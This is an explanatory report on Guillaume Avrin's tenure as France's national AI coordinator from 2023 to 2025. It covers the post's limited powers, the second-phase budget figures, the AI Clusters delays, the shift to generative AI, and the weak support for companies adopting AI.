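# Guillaume Avrin as France's national AI coordinator, 2023–2025

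## The post of national AI coordinator and Avrin's appointment

Guillaume Avrin is a French engineer who served as France's national AI coordinator (*coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle*) from January 2023 to mid-2025. The holder of the post coordinates the ministries' work on the national AI strategy, France's public programme for artificial intelligence. Avrin came to the job from a testing laboratory and ran the strategy's second phase, whose main aim was to spread AI through the economy. He worked from the economy ministry, with little more than one deputy as staff and no power to sign investment decisions.

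President Emmanuel Macron launched France's national AI strategy in March 2018, after the mathematician Cédric Villani delivered a report on AI to the government. Macron named four areas for action: research and higher education, open data, support for the industries that AI would affect most, and ethics. The first phase, from 2018 to 2022, dealt mainly with research. In its 2025 report *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle*, the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, put the state's commitments for those years at just under €1.3 billion.

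The government announced the second phase in November 2021 and carried out most of it between 2023 and 2025. The money came from France 2030, a €54 billion state investment plan for industry and innovation that Macron had presented the month before. AI is one of the plan's some twenty "acceleration strategies", each for one sector or technology. The Secrétariat général pour l'investissement (SGPI), an office of the prime minister, runs France 2030 and signs its investment decisions. The national AI coordinator has belonged since 2020 to the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's directorate for business and industrial policy, which also works on digital regulation and helps firms adopt digital tools.

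### From the prime minister's services to the economy ministry

The post began in the prime minister's directorate for the state's own digital systems, now known as Dinum, where the first coordinator worked from February 2018 to November 2019. The coordinator led a steering committee of nine ministries, the SGPI and a few public bodies. In June 2019 the government made the computer science institute Inria coordinator of the strategy's research side, which removed the largest item of spending from the national coordinator's direct responsibility.

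In March 2020 the government moved the post to the DGE because, according to the Cour des comptes, the industrial side of the strategy and the spread of AI through the economy had come to matter more. Renaud Vedel took over on 9 March, about four months after the first coordinator had left. According to the trade publication ActuIA, Vedel stayed until 13 July 2022, when he became chief of staff to Jean-Noël Barrot, the new minister for digital affairs. The economy ministry then advertised the coordinator's job as vacant from 1 October.

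The French government (2023) announced Avrin's appointment on 26 January 2023, more than six months after Vedel left the post. The announcement was made in the names of Barrot, the research minister, Sylvie Retailleau, and the head of the SGPI, Bruno Bonnell. Avrin held engineering degrees from CentraleSupélec and Arts et Métiers and a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience. He had been head of AI at the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), the national measurement and testing laboratory, where, according to the ministers' welcome, he had laid the methodological foundations for evaluating intelligent machines. He was also the first French AI expert to qualify with Cofrac, the body that accredits the country's laboratories and inspectors.

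Avrin's background was more technical than the ministry had asked for. The skills that ActuIA reproduced from the 2022 job notice were those of a senior administrator. They included knowledge of how government works, audit experience, the ability to lead a network and carry through a reform, and good English, but not knowledge of AI.

### What the coordinator could decide

The same notice describes the duties most fully. The coordinator was to draw up the strategy, win approval for it and see it carried out, including 25 measures in the second phase. The coordinator was also to be the point of contact for any part of the state involved in AI, and would give advisory opinions on draft rules, including the European regulation on AI. Other duties were to answer questions from the Conseil d'État (the state's highest administrative court and legal adviser) and the Cour des comptes, and to represent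 French policy at home and abroad.

In April 2025, when Avrin needed a new deputy, the Direction générale des entreprises, in *Adjoint(e) au coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle-MICIA-2 H/F* (2025), grouped the coordinator's work under four headings:

- investment, with €1.5 billion to spend through France 2030;
- coordination between ministries, so that their AI projects did not contradict one another;
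- contact with companies and laboratories, with a view to public-private partnerships;
- representation of France in international bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI.

The text does not reliably describe the situation in 2025. The directorate had evidently reused an older one, since it referred to a summit in December 2023 as still to come and gave the €1.5 billion first announced for the second phase, rather than the €1.1 billion or so that the state eventually programmed. The text is more useful for showing how the coordinator and deputy divided the work. The deputy kept the minutes and agendas of both committees that the coordinator chaired, tracked contracts and spending, drafted replies to parliament and auditors, and stood in for the coordinator at meetings. One of the two was to follow every scheme in the strategy while also helping to shape training policy and relations with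 the European Commission.

Because the coordinator had such a small staff, he depended on other administrations and worked with them through committees. The Cour des comptes describes two monthly committees, both chaired by the coordinator. The steering committee, the broader of the two, included the ministries, the national cybersecurity agency and the coordinators of related France 2030 strategies such as electronics, cloud computing and digital health. The strategic committee included the SGPI, the ministries most concerned, Inria and the two main agencies that distribute the funding: the Agence nationale de la recherche, which funds research, and Bpifrance, the public investment bank.

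A proposal for new spending then went through these steps:

1. The coordinator worked out the scheme with the administrations concerned and put forward a sum jointly with the SGPI.
2. The strategic committee settled the administrations' positions on it.
3. The ministerial steering committee for digital affairs, which oversees everything digital in France 2030 and also meets monthly, considered the scheme.
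4. Once the scheme had approval, the SGPI signed a formal investment decision.
5. For a decision above €15 million, the executive committee of France 2030, made up of the heads of the central directorates concerned, also had to approve, and so did the prime minister.

If nobody objects, a €10 million scheme can go from the strategic committee to the next meeting of the digital committee, and then to the SGPI for signature. A €20 million scheme passes through the same two committees but must then wait for the directors and the prime minister, which takes several months, according to the Cour des comptes. The coordinator has the same role in both cases, and it ends before the decision becomes binding.

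Most of the money probably took the longer route. The second phase had six schemes for research and higher education, and the four with budgets above €15 million made up about 98 per cent of the €688 million that the state programmed for this field. The share actually referred to the prime minister depends on whether each scheme counted as a single decision, but a coordinator who wanted to move large sums could hardly avoid the extra stage.

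The coordinator also did not choose who received the money. The Agence nationale de la recherche issues its own calls for projects, appoints an international jury, proposes the winners to the prime minister, signs the contracts and makes the payments. Bpifrance follows similar steps without outside juries. The coordinator had a good deal of influence over which schemes were put forward and how they were designed, but very little over what happened to them afterwards.

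### The argument over where the post should sit

If the second phase was meant to get companies to use AI, it makes sense to put the coordinator in the economy ministry, among the officials who deal with companies. The DGE also runs the France 2030 strategies for cloud computing, 5G and electronics, on which AI depends. The Cour des comptes says this helped when the state prepared a call for projects on embedded AI, which runs inside devices such as vehicles and robots. The AI and electronics teams wrote the call together, so they could take account of the chips that such systems need.

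One objection to this arrangement is that a directorate for business has no authority over schools, hospitals or the civil service, where much of the work on AI now lies. Reporting lines to ministers were also awkward for a time. In September 2024 the government included AI in a minister's title for the first time, but this secretary of state answered to the minister for higher education and research, while Avrin remained at the economy ministry. The AI portfolio moved to the economy ministry only in December 2024, under a new government.

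In spring 2025, the economy ministry's Direction générale des entreprises advertised for a deputy to Avrin. The notice warned applicants that the strategy's governance was under review and that the job might change or disappear within six months. The Cour des comptes was doing its audit fieldwork in the same weeks. It argued that AI now touched most public policies and that the state could no longer handle it as one France 2030 strategy among others.

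Its first recommendation was to replace the national coordinator with a general secretariat for AI directly under the prime minister. The secretariat would be responsible for all AI policy and its budget, and have authority over the public bodies carrying it out. It would also lead a network of AI coordinators in the ministries and have a proper team, formed by transferring existing staff. The DGE would keep responsibility for AI policy for companies, and Inria for research and training.

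The new office's location may be the least important part of this proposal. The first coordinator already worked in the prime minister's services, and the Cour des comptes is at least as critical of the governance of the first phase as of the second, counting more than twenty bodies with a direct role, which for some was not clearly defined. Because the post moved halfway through the first phase, the record cannot show which location worked better. No coordinator in either location has had the budget, staff and authority that the auditors would give the new office, and those would make a difference wherever it was.

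The auditors wanted the secretariat in place by the end of 2025. They approved their text on 6 October and published it in November, weeks before the deadline, which the government missed. Anne Le Hénanff, minister for AI since October 2025, presented her first three months' work and her priorities to members of parliament at the Assemblée nationale on 13 January 2026. Her opening statement did not mention a general secretariat (*Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff*, 2026).

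She had another occasion in April, when two senators, Michallet and Garnier (2026), questioned her on the day the Senate's business delegation adopted their study of AI in business. The study, *L'entreprise 5.0*, repeated the auditors' recommendation. Le Hénanff told the senators that bringing AI into an organisation, public or private, takes dedicated steering and involvement at the highest level, but she did not say who should do the steering for the state. In a written reply to them, her ministry did accept another of the auditors' findings, that the strategy had done too little to help companies adopt AI. By then the government had filled the old post again, which suggests it had chosen to keep the existing arrangement, at least for the time being.

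### Departure and succession

Avrin left in mid-2025 and became head of sales and public-sector business at Arlequin AI, a Paris start-up that makes software for analysing online information. The exact date is uncertain. ActuIA reported that he was in office until June and that the ministry was looking for a successor. Michallet and Garnier, who interviewed Avrin in February 2026 for their study, date his departure to July. The interview gives their date some weight, but a departure around the end of June would fit both accounts.

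Michallet and Garnier also report that a successor arrived in March 2026, but do not give a name there. By their dates, the post was vacant for about eight months, longer than in either earlier gap. The three gaps total nearly a fifth of the time between February 2018 and March 2026. The deputy's post may also have been empty during the latest gap, because the Direction générale des entreprises had advertised it as vacant from 25 July 2025, within weeks of Avrin's departure.

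The two senators concluded that nobody had steered the strategy in the meantime, and found this surprising for a policy that the government calls a national priority. Their conclusion is somewhat stronger than the vacancy alone supports, since the government launched a plan for AI in companies in July 2025 and Inria still had its own mandate for research and training. But both monthly committees had lost their chair, the one official whose job was to see the strategy as a whole.

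The vacancy came up again in parliament on 14 July 2026, when Antoine Valentin, a member of the Assemblée nationale for Haute-Savoie, submitted written question 16957, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*. He asked Le Hénanff which decisions the eight-month vacancy had delayed or prevented, and what would keep the strategy going if the post fell empty again. Valentin attributed the finding about the vacancy to the Cour des comptes. This must be a mistake, because the auditors finished their text in October 2025 and could not have recorded an arrival in March 2026. The likely source is the senators' study, where the same dates and nearly the same wording come directly after a summary of the auditors' work. The mistake does not affect the substance of his question. The minister had not published an answer a week later.

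## Running the second phase of the national AI strategy

When Avrin took office in January 2023, the second phase was already fourteen months old. Going by the dates the Cour des comptes gives, the state had committed money under only two of its schemes, one for training courses and one for chip research facilities. Avrin then had to change the plan while launching it, because that year the government moved money within France 2030 and made generative AI a priority.

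### What the budget figures count

Officials have given the second phase a budget of €2.2 billion, €2.1 billion, €2 billion and €1.5 billion. The state finally programmed €1,055 million.

The two highest figures date from the launch. In its press kit of 8 November 2021, the government promised €2.22 billion over five years, but the table in the same kit adds up to €2,137 million: €1,545 million of public money, €506 million expected from private partners and €86 million of EU funding. The government did not explain the difference of some €80 million. It may have counted the EU funding twice, or it may have mixed two versions of its calculations, since it put the share of PIA4, an investment programme later merged into France 2030, at €557 million on one page and €648 million on another.

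When the French government announced Avrin's appointment, it described a second phase of €2.2 billion "within France 2030" and did not mention that a good part of this was private money. Five months later, the government's *France 2030* (2023) separated the private money from the public. Avrin spoke of €2 billion on 28 May 2024, at a hearing on AI and information that the Ville de Paris transcribed in *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024). He did not break the sum down, but he was probably rounding the total that includes private money.

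Of the €1.5 billion in public money, €288 million was to come from ministries' ordinary budgets, public bodies, local authorities and the EU rather than from the state's investment plans. The Cour des comptes compares the €1,055 million programmed with the €1.5 billion announced and finds a fall of a third, but the €1,055 million includes only France 2030 money. Excluding the €288 million from the announced total, the fall is between 16 and 22 per cent, depending on the figure used for PIA4. ActuIA, in *Guillaume Avrin steps down as national AI coordinator and joins Arlequin AI*, credited Avrin with mobilising over €1.5 billion of public investment, which appears to be the sum announced in 2021.

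Some larger totals cover AI in the whole of France 2030, including health, transport and other fields with their own strategies. The Cour des comptes cites an estimate of €3.4 billion committed by the end of 2024. The OECD, in *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the French authorities expected €4 billion by the end of the plan, about €1 billion of it for the second phase. Such totals may explain why Avrin said at the Paris hearing that the first two phases together came to "perhaps" €6 billion at most. The auditors' figures for the two phases add up to about €2.3 billion, but adding the OECD's €1.85 billion for the first phase to the €4 billion gives nearly €6 billion.

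### Where the money went

The Cour des comptes divides the programmed budget into four fields. The table shows how much of each the state had committed and paid by 30 June 2025, about when Avrin left. The commitments and payments for adoption are the totals minus those for the other three fields.

| Field (€ million) | Programmed | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | 688 | 525 | 136 |
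| Embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI | 221 | 185 | 95 |
| Generative AI | 136 | 109 | 50 |
| Adoption by firms | 10 | about 10 | about 7 |
| Total | 1,055 | 830 | 289 |

"Frugal" AI needs little energy and data. "Trustworthy" AI covers testing and securing systems. It includes €36 million for the evaluation institute INESIA, though the state had not yet committed the money.

The programme's main aim was to spread AI through the economy, but research and higher education received 65 per cent of the funding and adoption by firms received 1 per cent. The emphasis on education predated Avrin. The November 2021 plan, whose title was about winning talent and turning science into economic success, gave half of its public money to skills. But it also set aside €259 million of public money for spreading AI, which included test facilities and software platforms as well as help for firms.

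By the end of June 2025, the state had committed 79 per cent of the budget and had paid 35 per cent of what it had committed, or 27 per cent of the whole budget. These payment figures overstate the pace of most schemes, because almost a third of all payments went to two items, a €50 million contribution to a European microelectronics project and nearly €40 million for extending a supercomputer. Half of the money still uncommitted belonged to one training scheme, *Compétences et métiers d'avenir*, which had used €89 million of its €200 million.

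### Three years to start the AI Clusters

The largest scheme, AI Clusters, has a budget of €360 million, a third of the total, for nine university-led centres of research and teaching. Four of the centres began as AI institutes in the first phase. Individual grants range from €20 million to €75 million. The centres trained about 39,000 people in 2023, from bachelor's to doctoral level and in continuing education, and aim to train more than 100,000 a year by 2030.

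The scheme went through these stages:

- November 2021: the government announced €500 million over five years for a few teaching centres of world rank.
- June 2023: the Agence nationale de la recherche published the call for applications, still with €500 million attached.
- July to November 2023: universities submitted their applications in stages.
- May 2024: Macron announced the nine winners and the reduced budget of €360 million.
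- November 2024: the state made its first commitments.

More than half of the three years had therefore passed before a university could apply. Going by the official calendar, the first commitments came closer to one year after the candidates submitted their bids, not two years as the Cour des comptes writes. The Agence nationale de la recherche, in *IA Cluster*, dates the call to 15 June 2023, and the government set the last application stage for 9 November of that year.

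The auditors blame the delay on the complicated governance of France 2030 and the wish for political confirmation at annual events such as Vivatech, the Paris technology fair. The timing supports the second explanation, since the call appeared just as Macron was presenting it at Vivatech. The auditors also accept that part of the delay was due to careful selection, which involved several exchanges between applicants and officials, and note that interim funding kept the older institutes running.

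It is hard to hold Avrin responsible for most of this, because the call came out within five months of his arrival and he had little control over the decisions after that.

The Cour des comptes also records a 20 per cent budget cut, from a starting point of €450 million rather than the publicly announced €500 million, and a reduction in the contracts from seven years to five. In the auditors' view, this renegotiation disrupted the selection and made the projects less ambitious. It also worsened an existing weakness, because the grants pay mainly for temporary staff, while a lasting degree course needs permanent lecturers. Companies were more willing to contribute than expected. The call required at least 20 per cent private co-financing, and most of the centres obtained well above that.

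By the end of June 2025 the state had paid the centres €61 million. The Paris School of AI, which had the largest grant, was due to open only in September 2025, according to Université PSL's *IA Cluster*. That was nearly four years after the first announcement.

### The turn to generative AI

The cut to AI Clusters helped make room for generative AI, which produces text, images, speech or code. Generative AI was not among the priorities of November 2021, although the government's press kit described a multilingual language model that a consortium led by the company Hugging Face was developing on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The finished model, Bloom, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, according to the Cour des comptes, but nobody brought together the companies and money needed to turn it into something like ChatGPT.

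After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, France seemed almost completely dependent on foreign technology in this field. The state stopped some schemes that it judged unconvincing, reduced others and added a fourth priority to the strategy. The new field came to include:

- €58 million for "digital commons", shared resources such as training data, test data and open models that other developers can build on;
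- €40 million to extend Jean Zay, and €10 million for the engineers who help its users;
- €27 million for partnerships between suppliers and users of generative AI;
- €1.2 million for ALT-EDIC, a European alliance for language technologies.

The supercomputer extension was by far the quickest. The government announced it in June 2023, committed the money in December and had paid almost all of it by mid-2025. The extension raised Jean Zay's capacity from 37 to 126 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), and operators kept the machine running during the work. Demand is still more than five times its capacity. The grants moved much more slowly. Excluding Jean Zay, the state had paid only 15 per cent of the money committed to generative AI, and it did not award the €27 million for partnerships until summer 2025.

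At the Ville de Paris hearing, Avrin said French companies had responded quickly. In 2023, he said, the country had gone from almost no one working on generative AI to 53 projects requesting more than €250 million. He did not name the call for projects, but it was probably the one for digital commons, which closed that October. If so, applicants requested over four times the amount the state eventually had available. The 53 applications are good evidence of interest in subsidies, but they include projects the state turned down and do not show how many applicants could have built a competitive model.

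The Cour des comptes calls the change of course a success and gives the coordinator part of the credit. It reports that he met the main founders, often before they had set up their companies or decided to develop them in France. The number of French companies working on text, images, voice and software agents soon rose from one at the start of 2023 to about ten. The auditors add that the digital commons call helped prompt investment in French companies and decisions to release open models, especially for images.

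The grants can have contributed little to the first successes. Avrin was already naming Mistral, Photoroom and Dust as companies known around the world at the hearing in May 2024, a month before the state made its first commitments under the digital commons call. If the strategy helped them at that stage, it must have been by other means, such as access to Jean Zay, the expectation of public support or the coordinator's contacts. The auditors do not try to separate these effects from those of private investment, or from what would have happened anyway.

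### Steering by experts

In 2021 the government had set numerical targets for the second phase, including capturing 10 to 15 per cent of the world market for embedded AI by 2025 and recruiting 15 leading foreign scientists by January 2024. In 2024, after the priorities changed, the administration settled on four indicators: the number of people trained, France's place in world AI rankings, the money raised by French AI start-ups and the share of companies using AI.

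The Cour des comptes found that officials used these indicators mainly to communicate results and updated them only once a year, which limited their value for managing the strategy. Avrin relied more on advice from senior experts, because indicators "would have risked" going out of date quickly. The OECD's account is more favourable and lists the strategy's performance indicators among the steps France had taken to monitor its policy. The two accounts are compatible, since the auditors do not dispute that the indicators existed.

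The reason given for relying on experts is convincing for technical priorities. A target for embedded AI written in 2021 could not have shown the need to start funding language models. But experts had missed the change too. The state consulted scientists widely when it designed its AI research programme from late 2021, and generative AI did not emerge as a priority. Other measures, such as the time between announcing a scheme and committing its money, would have stayed useful as the technology changed. The embedded, frugal and trustworthy field, with €221 million, had no indicator of its own. It shared one with generative AI, the total raised by French AI start-ups, which is a very poor measure of work on chips or testing.

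France rose from thirteenth place in the Global AI Index in September 2024 to fifth a year later. In the Global AI Vibrancy Ranking, compiled at Stanford University, it rose from fifth in 2021 to third in 2023 for research, training and infrastructure. The second phase can have contributed little to the Stanford result, because spending had hardly begun by then. The timing of the rise in the Global AI Index fits better, but eight places is a large rise for a national research system in one year, and the auditors consider it too soon to judge lasting effects.

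### Avrin on industrial sovereignty

At the Ville de Paris hearing, Avrin argued that French businesses work in French and would handicap themselves by adopting systems that work better in English. He said Mistral had the best generative models in the world for French, better than OpenAI's. He also said American image generators showed a similar bias, producing Victorian architecture rather than the Haussmann style of Paris when asked for buildings.

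He cited no test for the claim about Mistral. The French government was similarly generous that month, listing Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral Large as the most powerful current models "trained or developed in France", although the two Llama models are from the American company Meta. The evidence that the Cour des comptes gathered in 2025 supports a weaker claim. France was one of seven countries with models among the world's top 200, and several rankings put it first in Europe for generative AI. The auditors expressly left the United States and China out of the comparison. Inria had by then led the development of a leaderboard for language models adapted to French, which is a suitable test, but the auditors report no scores from it. Avrin's claim therefore remains unproven even for 2024, and a lead then would not establish one in 2025 or 2026, after several new generations of models.

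Avrin supported partnerships between French and American companies. He complained that the press had badly misreported Mistral's agreement with Microsoft. By his account, the agreement was not exclusive, and Microsoft had put in €19 million out of some €500 million and had no seat on the board. Mistral had since announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business, and he encouraged it to sign as many more as it could. The French cloud companies Scaleway and OVH sold mainly in France, so a developer that relied on them alone could not hope to export to the United States or India.

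Avrin was less comfortable with American capital, though he welcomed it as necessary for growth. American investors gave Mistral large sums, which it spent on computing power in the United States, so in his view France neither gained nor lost. That may be true of the cash, but the investors still own shares in Mistral, and it remains a customer of the cloud companies. Avrin did see a problem of balance, and wanted to bring in sovereign funds from the Gulf or Singapore. He thought that only Europe as a whole could match amounts like the 10 billion that Microsoft had put into OpenAI.

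Avrin saw the same mixture of benefit and dependence in the careers of French researchers. Mistral's founders, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had all worked for American companies. He argued that mathematics alone did not explain their success, since they were among perhaps fifty people in the world who had been able to train large models by trial and error on a supercomputer every day. Stanislas Polu of Dust had told him that at OpenAI he had the equivalent of the whole Jean Zay supercomputer to himself. Avrin concluded that France needed massive public investment in computing to train and keep such people at home. When Asma Mhalla, a political scientist speaking at the same hearing, asked whether Jean Zay was not supposed to do that, Avrin replied that it was, but that it was already very heavily used.

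His most specific idea was for the state to keep databases of French heritage on a public supercomputer and admit developers one at a time. A company such as Mistral would train its model there and pay for access, and the fees would go to the authors. The state would also know which models had used which works. If the state simply published the databases, he said, Google and others would download them at once, and neither French companies nor authors would gain.

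Avrin offered this as a possibility rather than settled policy. It is in some tension with the digital commons call, which the government had launched partly to fund open databases reflecting French and European culture. Open data helps small developers and researchers most, while paid access protects authors better and gives the state some control. According to the Cour des comptes, ALT-EDIC has since begun a dialogue between owners of cultural data and model developers, but the auditors do not report a paid system of the kind he described.

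Avrin told the hearing that France and Europe should use government purchasing to support their own AI companies, as the United States does, a view he described as almost forbidden to express. He questioned whether the French administration should rely only on open-source models that it runs itself, such as its assistant Albert, since this gives French suppliers no large public customer. The Cour des comptes later recommended using public procurement to help AI companies grow and to speed up the administration's use of AI.

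## Support for firms that adopt AI

The second phase was meant to spread AI through the economy, but only €10 million of its budget was for helping companies adopt it. The Cour des comptes found significant progress in the growth of the AI industry itself. France had more than 1,000 AI start-ups in 2025, twice as many as in 2021, and they raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. But the auditors thought an immense amount of work remained to get other companies to use AI.

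The effort went somewhat beyond the €10 million, since officials also expected training courses, shared platforms and open-source software to spread AI. But these mostly help companies that already have some idea of how they want to use it.

### Avrin's economic argument

At the Ville de Paris hearing in May 2024, Avrin argued that France had to win the contest for business AI, with embedded AI for production lines and transport. He said American and Chinese companies were very strong in consumer AI, thanks to their platforms and social networks, but less so in business AI. France and Europe also had a dense industrial base, which produced large amounts of data for training models and offered places to use them. Avrin also cited the trade deficit, saying that France was living on credit and could not do so forever, so its companies had to become more competitive and export more. He called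 this a race against time, and said that in fifty years there might be no France left, or one with a much lower standard of living.

Avrin gave no figures for the deficit. France imports more goods than it exports, but whether a country lives on credit also depends on its trade in services and its income from abroad. AI does not necessarily improve the balance either. A manufacturer that becomes more productive may export more, but if it rents American software and computing power to do so, its imports rise first.

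There is still little evidence that AI has made French companies more competitive. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Banque de France, 2026) found that AI was spreading quickly but that productivity gains remained limited. Most companies used general-purpose tools for work such as sales and administration. Only the more knowledge-intensive sectors had built AI more deeply into production and innovation.

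This pattern also weakens Avrin's claim about the business market. According to the Cour des comptes, three American companies dominate cloud computing in France and offer generative AI tools with their storage services, so they already have access to many French businesses. Avrin's claim about AI in machines is better supported. The auditors also see a possible advantage over the United States and China there, because the French transport industry needs the technology.

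Industrial data gives companies an advantage only if they can use it. In the French government's *Le plan pour diffuser l’IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025), ministers cited a survey in which 43 per cent of small, medium-sized and mid-sized companies did no data analysis.

The results in embedded AI are mixed. The state committed €65.6 million to a call for projects and had paid €18.3 million of it by mid-2025, but the auditors still describe the field as fragile. Several French hardware companies are among the best placed in Europe, but they struggle to stand out from foreign competitors and to raise money. Demand is growing quickly, especially among large companies. If these large companies buy their components abroad, they may become more competitive, as Avrin wanted, without doing much to build a French embedded AI industry.

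Avrin thought AI adoption would take more than good technology. He told the hearing that self-driving cars would not appear on French roads if no company would insure them, and that judges and lawyers would face more and more disputes about AI but had no training for it. He wanted the strategy to train all these intermediaries, because they give customers and suppliers the security to deal with each other.

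The example works well for cars, since motor insurance is compulsory in France, but less well for office software, which many companies have adopted without waiting for insurers or the courts. The strategy also did little about the problem. None of the schemes in the auditors' budget tables is specifically for insurers, judges or lawyers. Courses combining AI with another profession made up a very small share of the training the strategy funded, though officials did not track that share precisely.

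### The AI Challenges and IA Booster

The first phase had already shown that a working demonstration does not necessarily lead to adoption. The state paid for about a dozen "AI Challenges", which supported ten companies and seven public bodies in defence and security, health, the environment, and transport. The DGE later evaluated the programme and found that the sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten.

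According to the DGE's evaluation, this was because nobody had rigorously tested whether the systems were robust enough for the particular use. This supports Avrin's view that buyers need assurance as well as technology. It also suggests that the programme should have included testing from the start, since a sponsor can hardly put a system into service without knowing how often it fails.

The second phase had only one scheme for adoption, IA Booster, which Bpifrance ran for small, medium-sized and mid-sized companies. It was an exception to the general approach of France 2030, which is to support suppliers of technology rather than their customers. The state paid part of the cost of individual consultancy. The scheme had four planned levels:

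- **Awareness.** More than 20,000 people took part in webinars and online training, and nearly 1,000 companies completed an online self-assessment.
- **Diagnosis.** About 700 companies began a paid study of their data and possible uses of AI, which generally took two to three months.
- **Choice of system.** About 120 of these companies then paid for help in selecting suitable products and drawing up a plan to introduce them.
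- **Trial.** Companies would have had advice while they tried out a system, but Bpifrance never offered this for lack of money.

Companies took eight to ten months to get from a first intention to a project ready to carry out. Every diagnosis identified simple and inexpensive uses. The auditors report that the companies adopted many different kinds of AI, and that their managers would not otherwise have considered the subject so quickly or methodically. They do not report how many companies had a system in regular use afterwards, or what those companies gained.

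The national coordinator's office, which Avrin still led during the audit fieldwork, was less supportive of the scheme than the companies were. It considered the impact limited and the results mixed, because the approach could not reach large numbers of companies and hardly addressed a need that private consultants would leave unmet. The state did not renew the budget.

The costs support the first criticism. By the end of June 2025, beneficiaries had received €7.5 million across all services, or about €10,000 for each company that began a diagnosis. At that rate, supporting 10,000 companies would have cost around €100 million, nearly a tenth of the whole second-phase budget. The government cut IA Booster's planned budget from €25 million to €10 million in 2023, but even the original amount would have covered fewer than 2,500 companies.

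Avrin's office also promoted cheaper measures, which the DGE carried out without money from the strategy. In early 2025, nearly 600 respondents to a call named *IA au service de l'efficience* ("AI for efficiency") described their experience of adopting AI. The DGE was also preparing an observatory to publish uses of AI that already worked. Officials hoped that companies would copy their competitors once they saw the results. This approach could reach far more companies than individual consultancy, but the auditors thought these efforts were also modest for the size of the task.

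### How many companies use AI

In 2024 officials adopted two indicators for companies with more than ten staff. The share using AI tailored to their needs was to rise from 7 per cent in 2025 to 20 per cent in 2030, and the share using off-the-shelf AI from 15 to 40 per cent. The auditors' table labels the figures for both years as targets, so the 2025 figures may not be measurements.

Lefebvre (2026) reported in *The Share of Enterprises Using Artificial Intelligence Tripled Between 2023 and 2025*, a study for the national statistics institute Insee, that 18 per cent of companies with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in 2025. Insee had recorded 6 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024. The 2025 rate was 58 per cent among companies with 250 or more employees, but only 12 per cent in hotels and restaurants and 9 per cent in transport and storage. Because the overall figure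 counts any kind of AI, it does not show whether France met either of its 2025 targets.

Other surveys give higher figures. CRÉDOC, a research centre that surveyed very small, small and medium-sized companies for the DGE, found that 26 per cent used AI for work in 2025, up from 5 per cent in 2023. In a Bpifrance poll of June 2025, 58 per cent of the heads of small to mid-sized companies considered AI a matter of survival, but only 32 per cent were using it. The Banque de France reported that by early 2026, 67 per cent of companies with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, though mostly in a limited or experimental way. Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey counts as use, and generative AI costs very little to try.

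The Cour des comptes concluded in November 2025 that the expected acceleration and mass adoption had not taken place. The Insee study, published eight months later, did show an acceleration, but it is hard to credit the strategy with it. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of companies using AI rose from 8 to 20 per cent across the European Union, the same twelve-point increase as in France, so French companies kept pace with their neighbours but did not catch up. In its reply to the senators Michallet and Garnier, the ministry accepted that the strategy had done too little in this area.

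### The case for supporting suppliers first

There were reasons for putting research and suppliers first. When the government cut IA Booster in 2023, it preferred to invest in French AI start-ups that could spread their products quickly and widely. Officials expected this to do more for the economy than advising companies one at a time. Subsidizing customers also risks paying them for what they would have done anyway. France had almost no generative AI industry when ChatGPT appeared, so money for adoption might well have gone largely to American products.

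The auditors accept that a general-purpose technology often takes decades to spread, and that companies looking for the best and safest product may not choose a French one. But they argue that adoption across the economy could contribute far more to growth than the AI industry alone. The Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, similarly expects the competitive advantage of the next decade to go to the companies that integrate AI best, rather than those that build the best AI.

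The argument for funding suppliers justifies giving them most of the money, but it does not really explain why customers' share was as low as 1 per cent. Cutting IA Booster saved only €15 million, and the state could have tried other ways of helping customers. The auditors suggest, for example, testing difficult uses of AI in cycles of three to six months, rather than the eighteen months an ordinary call for projects takes.

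### The Osez l'IA plan

The government launched a much larger plan for adoption, *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"), on 1 July 2025, about when Avrin left. Clara Chappaz, then minister for AI, presented it as the last building block of the national strategy. By 2030, the French government wants 80 per cent of small, medium-sized and mid-sized companies to use AI, up from 13 per cent. The targets are 50 per cent for very small companies, up from 8 per cent, and 100 per cent for large groups, up from 53 per cent. The main measures were:

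- a network of 300 "AI ambassadors" to explain the technology to companies around the country;
- an online AI academy, as part of an effort to train 15 million working people by 2030;
- a ten-day diagnosis by an expert, with the state paying 40 per cent, for companies with a turnover of at least €1 million;
- state-guaranteed loans of up to several hundred thousand euros;
- an 18-month programme for 100 companies, covering half of up to €60,000 in development costs;
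- grants of €100,000 to €10 million for breakthrough projects, under the name *Pionniers de l'IA*.

The government announced €200 million for the support measures, twenty times the budget of IA Booster. The auditors put Pionniers de l'IA at €100 million, so about half of the total probably goes to developing new technology rather than helping companies use existing tools. The diagnoses continue those of IA Booster, and the programme for 100 companies would provide some of the practical help that Bpifrance could not offer.

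The 80 per cent target is difficult to assess because the government did not define precisely what counts as using AI. The 13 per cent baseline comes from a 2024 survey for France Num, the state's programme for digitalising small companies. CRÉDOC, which works on the same series, reports that use among very small to medium-sized companies had doubled to 26 per cent by the next edition. That rise came too early for the plan to explain much of it. Companies may come close to 80 per cent with little help from the state if occasional use of a chatbot counts, but the target is far more ambitious if AI has to be part of their regular operations.

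In July 2026, the Direction générale des Entreprises published a catalogue of AI products for small to mid-sized companies, as the plan had promised. *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* lists 88 suppliers, most of them offering products that a customer can install without in-house expertise. The directorate reviewed the applications, but the catalogue contains only short descriptions and no test results. Some suppliers advertise large savings or 99 per cent accuracy, and one entry consists of a slogan. Buyers therefore still lack evidence that the products are robust, and a lack of such evidence had held back the AI Challenges.

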